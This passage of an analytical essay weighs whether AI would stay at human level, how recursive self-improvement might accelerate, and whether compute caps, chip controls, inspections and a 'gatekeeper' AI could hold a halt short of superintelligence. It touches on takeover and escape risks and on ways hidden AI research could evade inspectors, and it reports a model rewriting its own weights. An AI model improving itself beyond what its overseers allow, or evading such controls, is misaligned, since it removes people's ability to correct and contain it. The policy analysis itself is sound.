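The historical reply is that some democracies have already lived through enormous change. The American constitution has been in force since 1789, while the country has gone from muskets to nuclear weapons and from farms to factories and then offices. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from 47 to 74 in the past 75 years, according to the Energy Institute. Bostrom himself finds no civilisation that its own inventions destroyed rather than transformed, though he puts this down to luck.

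This is good evidence that technological change doesn't have to bring down a society, but weaker evidence that a given society will survive. Germany and Italy lost their democracies between the world wars, France has changed its constitution many times, and the United States fought a civil war. The societies that survived also reformed their institutions, extending the vote, building public schools and introducing pensions as industry changed what people needed and could demand.

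People adapted to past technologies over decades, by trial and error. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that speed, a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of inventions before the next election. AI could help it draft laws quickly, but voters would still need time to learn what the laws did.

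The bigger difference is that people on a basic income would have to renegotiate after each upheaval without the leverage that workers and soldiers once had. The record of the industrial democracies is therefore encouraging for a society that grows at 2 to 5 per cent a year and whose voters own shares or control the police, but it gives little reason for optimism about a society that goes through a century of inventions in ten years while a few owners control the machines.

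### Whether a society could choose to go slowly

A society might decide that 2 per cent growth is plenty. Its economy would still be seven times as large after a century, and voters would have longer to respond to each invention. But slowing the economy wouldn't be enough. Making a new pathogen takes a laboratory and very little energy, so a country could do it without increasing its energy use. The society would also have to slow down research, or at least the dangerous parts of it.

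A complete halt to technological development looks close to impossible. Bostrom notes that enough people would have to want it, and that it would have to cover every country and underground movement and last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it, for example through worldwide surveillance, might also change human life as much as the forbidden inventions would. He regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He prefers "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. For example, it matters whether a vaccine for a new disease arrives before or after the means to make the disease.

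A country that slowed down alone would fall behind. If it grew at 2 per cent a year while a rival that began at the same size grew at 5, the rival would be twice as large after 24 years and more than four times as large after 50. The country could keep growing slowly only if it had a secure deterrent or if its rivals agreed to slow down too.

Its own citizens might also object. If the payment follows GDP, recipients who chose growth of 2 per cent a year over 5 per cent would, after 30 years, have less than half the income they could have had, in exchange for safety they couldn't see. They might still accept this after a frightening accident, but support could fade as people forgot it.

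In this scenario, most of the acceleration would come from AI systems doing research. A society that wanted to go slowly would therefore have to limit how many of them ran and what they worked on. Designing better AI might be the hardest work to forbid.

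## Whether AI would stay at human level

Unless somebody forbids it, AI that can do nearly all paid work can also help to design better AI. Many people conclude that human-level AI would be only a short stage on the way to superintelligence, so the society in this scenario would end itself even if nobody cut the basic income. Their argument has five steps:

1. Minds much better than human ones are physically possible.
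2. AGI can do AI research.
3. Its owners would put many copies of it to work on that research.
4. Nothing would stop the improvement until AI was far beyond human ability.
5. AI would therefore stay at human level only briefly.

### From one brilliant machine to a population of researchers

The mathematician I. J. Good published an early version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

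Good starts with a machine that is already smarter than everybody, so he doesn't explain how AI would get past human level. He also assumes that a machine's ability to design a better one is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but each improvement might be harder than the last. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the main issue, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

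*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a growing population of AI researchers of ordinary ability, rather than Good's single machine. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast, because developers train leading models with about 4.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, and keep learning to use it more efficiently. Once AI's total matches that of human researchers, the combined total starts to grow at AI's rate.

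### Whether AGI could and would do the research

Human brains are probably not the best possible thinkers. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a computer can be larger and use more power. Programs already beat the best human players at chess and Go.

The methods that produced AGI might not be able to produce anything smarter, even if smarter systems are physically possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an intelligence explosion needs an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to get smarter systems. If engineers reached AGI by copying a human brain, they might not know how to build anything better. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so imitation alone might leave them near the level of the best human work. However, developers also train them on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check,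 and models can get better at those without human examples to copy.

AGI could do AI research almost by definition, since AI research is paid work. But a definition that covers only "nearly all" work could again leave out part of it. If AI did everything except choose which ideas to pursue, progress would be limited by how fast human researchers could choose them. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast.

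Anthropic has already met this limit. Its engineers shipped about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now struggle to review it all. The work that only people can do may keep shrinking, though. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 chose a better next step than the human researcher in 51 per cent of the cases Anthropic tested, and by April 2026 a newer model did so in 64 per cent.

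Owners would have strong reasons to assign AI workers to AI research, because a better model earns more money. If a society that had automated thirty million jobs moved one in a hundred of its AI workers to this research, it would have 300,000 AI researchers.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) suggests that an AI might hold back from improving itself if it could do so only by building other AIs with goals of their own, because it would have to worry about controlling them, just as people worry about controlling it. This might restrain an AI that acted for itself, but in the scenario considered here people own the machines and decide what they work on. For AI to stay at human level, the owners would have to hold back too.

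### What a doubling of research effort buys

The fourth step is the weakest, because it depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all AI research and nobody adds chips. If the AI researchers halve the computing that an AI worker needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Each round of improvement is bigger than the last if r is above one, and smaller if r is below one.

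The table starts with a single doubling of research effort. In every round, the gain in efficiency from the previous round becomes extra effort.

| Round | Gain if r = 1.4 | Total so far | Gain if r = 0.7 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 3.9 times | 10 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 6.7 times | 69 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

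When r is 0.7, the total never goes above five times, however many rounds follow. But that limit applies only to the effect of one push. The researchers keep working afterwards, so progress slows down when r is below one but doesn't stop. Suppose twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With r at 1.4, each further doubling takes 18 per cent less time than the one before, and AI becomes a thousand times as efficient in under five years. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and the same gain takes about 53 years.

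If r is exactly one, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. A post on the blog of Princeton's CITP points out that such growth doesn't have to be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, but slowly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate r in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level, while developers' research staff and research computing have each roughly tripled. Because efficiency and research inputs have grown at about the same rate, the estimate of r is about one, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. The data are too poor to show which side of the boundary r is on.

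This estimate comes from years when laboratories were adding both researchers and chips. If both matter equally, doubling the researchers alone raises effective effort by only 41 per cent, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. An r of 1.4 then becomes 0.7. So if AI research needs more chips as well as more researchers, it could gradually slow rather than accelerate on its own.

### Chips, data and easy gains

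Research uses a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments, and only 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. If a million AI researchers had to wait for those chips, they might achieve little more than a thousand would.

More efficient algorithms would shorten the queue, because each experiment would need less computing. AI could also try ideas on small models first, but some ideas work only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T rises too. They concede that researchers may have found algorithms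 of this kind because chips were becoming more plentiful, and might have found other kinds if the supply of chips hadn't been growing.

The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Profits from better AI can pay for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop, but a slower one, because factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition slows construction further, and Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Eventually, the total cost of chips would exceed what the economy could pay.

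Data could also run short. One researcher they cite argues that most of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Developers can filter out poor text only once, but AI could help write new practice problems. This works well where a computer can mark the answers. It is much harder for skills such as running a company, where marking an answer may require waiting a year to see what happened.

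AI might also make the easy improvements first and then be unable to make the harder ones. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the high ones to people.

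METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI models could speed up the training of a small language model. People had competed for years to do this, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Newer models may do better, so the result is stronger evidence that gains get harder to find than that AI can't find them.

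Some research steps have to be done one after another, even with plenty of chips and data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Trammell. According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has taken over research.

### When more intelligence stops helping

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording argues that extra intelligence helps less and less with a given task. However clever a baseball player is, some balls are too far away to catch, because arms and legs can move only so fast. Kording thinks most of the economy works like this, because making things takes both intelligence and physical inputs such as machines, buildings and people's presence, and neither can easily replace the other. One of his examples is drug trials, which need patients as well as ideas.

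A reader of his post replies that robots may be limited mainly by poor software. If so, better AI would soon improve the physical inputs too. That would speed up factory work more than clinical trials, because patients would still take just as long to respond to treatment.

Kording's argument gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform medicine or construction within months, but much weaker reason to think that superintelligence won't appear. Experiments on AI models are computations, so AI researchers spend less time waiting for physical processes than most scientists do. The point at which more intelligence stops helping may also differ greatly between fields. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses as well as anyone could, but no one has shown that people are close to the limit in persuasion, hacking or military planning. A system far better than people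 at those three could end the society's arrangements even if it never cured a disease.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL4 or AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

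The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and AI may be leading the quarter of the work that matters least. By Amdahl's law, if that 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 35 per cent faster. AI also speeds up much of the rest, so the actual gain could be larger.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam sees no upward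 trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rely on AI far more than they did. The typical researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from the company's report that Willison (2026) reproduces. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first public model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's own safety framework, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

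These figures measure how much researchers use AI and how much work it does, but the argument is about how fast AI improves. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to confidential research and unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR concluded the models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next year, but it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

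Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and that it redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate of 80 per cent. Still, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion and that a staff survey gave readers little information. The finding of 1.9 is probably the best available measure of the pace at one company, and is a large change for a single year.

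It doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and better tools might have raised the pace once without raising it again. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If x is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, their condition is

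r × x × 6.5 > 1.

A model gains 6.5 points when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. If r is one, x has to be above 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's help was hard to detect, so x comes to about 9 per cent a point. For x to reach 15 per cent, Claude would have had to make the engineers about ten times as productive.

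Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points, and they see signs that the latest points are worth more than the earlier ones. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Experiments in which a system changes itself directly are much less advanced. Wen's review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The latest example comes from a November 2026 preprint, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). A model edited some of the numbers that store what it has learned, and its score on held-out mathematics problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original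 model, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

### A ceiling, decades or months

There is almost no evidence that AI would stay at human level permanently. Its abilities improve unevenly. Current models already beat people given 8 to 40 hours on some optimisation problems, yet they often fail at complicated debugging. By the time AI matched people at their last few jobs, it would probably be far ahead of them at many others. AI would stay at human level only if every ability stopped improving near the point that people happen to have reached, even though computers and brains have very different limits.

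A pause of decades is possible but would require three conditions to hold together. The return r would have to stay below one after AI took over the research, and growth in the chip stock would have to slow almost to nothing. When r is 0.7, each doubling of the chip stock eventually makes AI five times as efficient, as in the table, so even if the stock doubled only once every five years, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in a little over twenty years. The pause would also require that nobody discover a fundamentally better way to build AI, because a single discovery anywhere could end it.

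Nobody knows how much more efficient AI would have to become to count as superintelligence. If ability rises very slowly with efficiency, even a thousandfold gain might not be enough. This uncertainty is the main reason not to dismiss a long pause. According to gentic.news, Anthropic considers a stall in progress the least likely of three futures, but the company has a commercial interest in people believing that progress will continue.

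A pause of months or a few years fits the evidence much better. Training runs take months, new data centres take longer, and people still have to check the work. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could get past these delays. A 2025 METR survey asked how likely it was that growth in the effective computing behind AI would triple in pace by 2029. Experts put the chance at 20 per cent, and highly accurate forecasters put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (Exame, 2026) reported a statement from September in which more than twenty researchers wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

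A society might get little warning that a pause was ending. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the relevant evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

If nobody restrained AI, the scenario could last a century only if progress leveled off after machines could do nearly all paid work but before they could do much more. The scenario itself makes this less likely, because automating a country's jobs brings in profits that can buy more chips. Progress would have to stay level even as companies bought more chips, in every country and laboratory, for as long as people wanted the society to continue.

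## Agreements to stop short of superintelligence

Unless AI progress stops by itself, AI can stay at human level only if people agree on a limit and enforce it on every country and company.

### Where Aguirre would draw the line

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a detailed proposal for stopping short of superintelligence. He thinks AI becomes too dangerous when it combines autonomy (carrying out long tasks without supervision), generality (coping with work that nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts). His proposed rules get stricter with each of these properties a system has.

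| Strong in | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One property | GPT-4 (general), self-driving cars (autonomous), the protein-modelling program AlphaFold (intelligent) | Possibly a safety case before release, depending on the use |
| Two | The game-playing program MuZero (general and intelligent) | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Full AGI | Government approval before training, then guaranteed limits on risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
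| All three, and above the computing caps | Superintelligence | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the caps |

Nobody can yet give the guarantees in the third row, so in practice he would bar AGI for now.

The caps limit computing because inspectors can measure it more easily than they can measure ability. The computing behind an AI's output, including its training, could total at most 10²⁷ operations, and a running system could do at most 10²⁰ operations a second. No model had reached the first cap when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. But if the largest model had used a fifth of it, and training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a model would have reached the cap about a year later. A government that adopted the first cap now might have to withdraw models people already use, which Aguirre expects to be extremely hard.

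The cap on speed matters more here, because it limits how many copies can work on one problem. On the lowest estimate of the brain's computing speed, the cap of 10²⁰ operations a second is enough for 10,000 AI workers at human speed. The firm described at the start, with a million copies at fifty times human speed, would need 5,000 times that. It could still run the copies as thousands of separate systems if the systems didn't use one another's work. Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected an output, but he stops counting where a person has made a significant change. A firm might therefore link its systems by having people edit the work that passes between them.

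Aguirre would also change liability law. Companies would have to pay for any harm done by a system with all three properties, even if they had been careful, and everyone who helped build or run it would share the liability. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. Developers would face only ordinary liability if they showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing power. Legislators could make these changes quickly, but no company could pay for the collapse of a society. Aguirre agrees that society will eventually have to rely mainly on regulation.

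His plan supports only part of this scenario. AI that can do nearly all paid work has all three properties, so he would stop development before a society living on basic income emerged. He still expects huge job losses and thinks some form of basic income or basic assets will probably be necessary, but he cites Korinek's models as a reason to stop while automation still raises wages. He accepts that human-level AI might be manageable in itself, but objects that it wouldn't stay at human level unless a few parties controlled it and none felt pressure to race.

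A society that wanted AGI but not superintelligence could adopt his caps and inspections, but it would have much less room for error. It would have to permit AI good enough to replace AI researchers, then stop people from using it to do AI research.

### What people have promised so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, with which Aguirre is affiliated, published a nonbinding statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by November. The statement would allow human-level AI, so it fits this scenario better than Aguirre's plan does.

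In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi endorses the request and takes the letter as evidence that many insiders expect automated research to accelerate soon.

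The American government can already block or delay access to some models. Fortune reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But restricting access to a finished model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He called for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The news agency ANI (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to only one of his three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. The other two steps, coordination within the industry and between countries, need others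 to agree. In November, OpenAI released the model it rated "High" for self-improvement.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but they could keep every promise they have made under it and still build superintelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

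The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In this name, "super intelligence" means AI in general. Trump has ordered officials to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Chinese government calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but neither agreed to limit its AI.

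Before the US-China summit in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Talks like these could lead to a treaty, but a treaty to halt AI progress would require Trump to accept the kind of global rule he opposed in Shenzhen.

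### Why a state might break an agreement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may have to slow, though no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. Governments face the same problem. Suppose two governments each score a lasting halt at 60, sole control of a superintelligence at 100, and either losing control of one or living under a rival's at 0. Both think that whoever builds a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, and that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives each government's expected score.

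| | B keeps the halt | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the halt** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 90 |
| **A races** | A 90, B 0 | A 45, B 45 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 45 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone can't solve it.

The result depends on how likely each government thinks it is to control a superintelligence. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, racing alone is worth 50, so each prefers the halt as long as the other keeps it. But a government that expects the other to race will still race too, because racing is then worth 25 and halting is worth 0. These governments therefore need reassurance that the other will keep the halt more than they need the threat of punishment for breaking it. Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern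 controlling General Motors. He puts the chance close to zero, and a government that believed him would have no reason to race.

He therefore wants the United States and China each to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons before they negotiate. He notes that states have a better record of choosing not to develop a technology than of preventing a great power from developing one it badly wants. This makes persuading leaders at least as important as drafting a treaty. Persuading them will be harder if AI systems have been obedient for years.

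The table also assumes that a rival does nothing while the other side races. Aguirre argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, that a nuclear-armed state might attack a project it expected to end its independence. The threat of attack could deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a war.

### What inspectors could see

Inspection makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of finding a secret project in time to stop it, and that sanctions then leave the cheating state with a score of 20. If the state is 90 per cent confident of controlling a superintelligence, cheating is worth 90(1 − q) + 20q. The state keeps the halt if that value is no more than 60, so q must be at least 43 per cent. The next table gives the required chance of detection for other values.

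| Value of the halt to the government | 90% confident of control | 70% confident | 50% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| 60 | 43% | 20% | None needed |
| 80 | 14% | None needed | None needed |

Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all secret projects and still deter a fairly confident government. Inspectors also reassure each side that the other isn't racing, so even the governments in the last column might want them.

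Large data centres are hard to hide, and very few companies can make advanced chips. Aguirre would also build controls into the chips. An inspector could locate a chip by timing its reply to a coded message. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Other controls would let a chip connect only to approved chips, or make it stop after a set amount of computing until it received a new licence.

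Several governments could share control of the licences, so that a chip would need permission from, say, three out of five to run. No single country could then veto another's computing. But in a society where AI does nearly all the work, three governments acting together could stop a fourth country's food deliveries and hospitals. Even an honest country would want some chips outside the system for emergencies, and inspectors couldn't easily tell that reserve from a secret project.

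Aguirre would protect privacy by letting inspectors measure how much computing takes place without seeing data or models. Inspectors could detect a huge training run, but they would probably miss a company that moved one in a hundred of its AI bookkeepers to AI research, because the same chips would be doing about the same amount of computing. To catch that, they would need to know what work the AIs were doing, which would expose every firm's secrets.

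### How a fixed cap wears away

Hidden researchers could weaken the halt without breaking the cap on training, because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap permits 243 (3⁵) times as much effective training after five years. The table also gives the number of H100 chips needed to train, in 100 days, a model that matches one trained at today's cap. It assumes the chips always run at full speed, so real projects would need more.

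| Years | Effective training, 3 times a year | Chips needed to match today's cap | Effective training, 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 116,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 39,000 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 4,300 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 480 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2 | 14 |

The threefold rate is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent years, when laboratories were adding staff and chips. A halt would probably lower this rate, because researchers could no longer test ideas in ever larger models. The last column uses a slower rate for illustration, at which a fixed cap might stay useful for a decade or more. But the rate could also rise, because a society with AGI has far more potential researchers than we do.

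Aguirre's plan allows an international agency to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Cutting it by two-thirds a year would cancel a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, and honest users would lose nothing, because better algorithms would give them the same ability with less computing. But a lower cap would be harder to enforce. After a little over four years, the cap would fall below 10²⁵ operations, the level at which his plan starts requiring companies to report training, and inspectors would be looking for about 1,200 chips instead of 116,000.

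Chips also get cheaper. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, a rate that would cut it to a sixth in five years. He concedes that a cap on computing could become useless and that governments might have to regulate systems' capabilities instead. His plan was meant to gain time, and it could do that well. But for a society to last for centuries, the yearly risk of a breach needs to fall, and under a fixed cap that risk would probably rise.

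### An AI that guards the limit

Tegmark's gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only job is to block rivals, is meant to solve this problem permanently. It would interfere as little as possible with everything else, so human-level AI would keep doing the work and the state would keep paying the basic income.

The gatekeeper would itself be a superintelligence, which contradicts the scenario's premise, though daily life might still look the same. The bigger objection is that people would have to build it and get its goal exactly right on the first attempt, which is the danger the halt was meant to avoid. If its definition of "interfering" were slightly wrong, it might close every university, and nobody could correct it.

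The gatekeeper would also be hard to build without a war. If one country built it alone, rivals would see that country winning the race and stopping everyone else, and they might attack before the gatekeeper was finished. If countries built it together, they would first need the kind of agreement that the gatekeeper was supposed to replace. They would need that agreement only once, though, whereas a treaty has to survive every change of government. Later generations couldn't lift a permanent ban, though both Aguirre and the signatories of the 2025 statement want people to be able to. If the builders included a way to lift it, anyone who wanted superintelligence would try to take control of that mechanism.

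A gatekeeper might not have to be superintelligent. A large staff of human-level AI inspectors might be enough to find a group of humans and human-level AIs who are secretly trying to build a superintelligence, although people would probably need another superintelligence to stop one that already exists. This weaker gatekeeper would fit a scenario without superintelligence, and people could correct or replace it. But it would have to find every project early and would need access to nearly all computers. Whoever commanded it could also use it to watch political opponents.

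### What a halt does to the basic income

A halt would probably slow growth, leaving the state less to tax than if AI kept improving, but that wouldn't make the basic income unaffordable. If growth fell from 5 to 2 per cent a year, a payment of $1,000 a month that kept up with prices would still shrink as a share of GDP. After 30 years it would cost 7 per cent of GDP, compared with 2.9 per cent if growth had stayed at 5 per cent. People could also keep finding new uses for the AI they had. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

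If licensing also slowed the production of chips, computing would stay expensive. Wages could then stay higher under Restrepo's ceiling, because replacing a worker would cost employers more. The state would collect less from owners of machines, but fewer people would depend entirely on the basic income.

The meters used to enforce the halt could also help collect taxes. A government that knew how much computing each data centre did, and could refuse to renew its licence, would have strong leverage over owners who hid their profits. This would make it harder for owners to stop funding the basic income, at least while voters controlled the government. A ruler who didn't answer to voters could use the same licences to make the owners obey, and then stop paying the basic income.

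Prosperity can also make the halt more secure. In the inspection table, raising the value of the halt from 40 to 80 lowers the required chance of detection from 71 to 14 per cent for the most confident government. A basic income could have some of this effect, because people who live comfortably have more to lose from a dangerous race. But the table uses the halt's value to the government, and rulers who keep most of the income for themselves may care little about how their citizens live. One country's basic income also does not reduce its rival's motive to cheat, so both populations would have to be well off and able to influence their governments.

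Even then, some people would have good reasons to want the halt to end. Aguirre accepts that without AGI, cures for many diseases would take longer to find, and he calls this "a real cost". Stopping at human-level AI would do less harm, since AGI could do medical research, but people would still die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. No basic income would compensate the parents of a dying child, and they could vote to end the halt.
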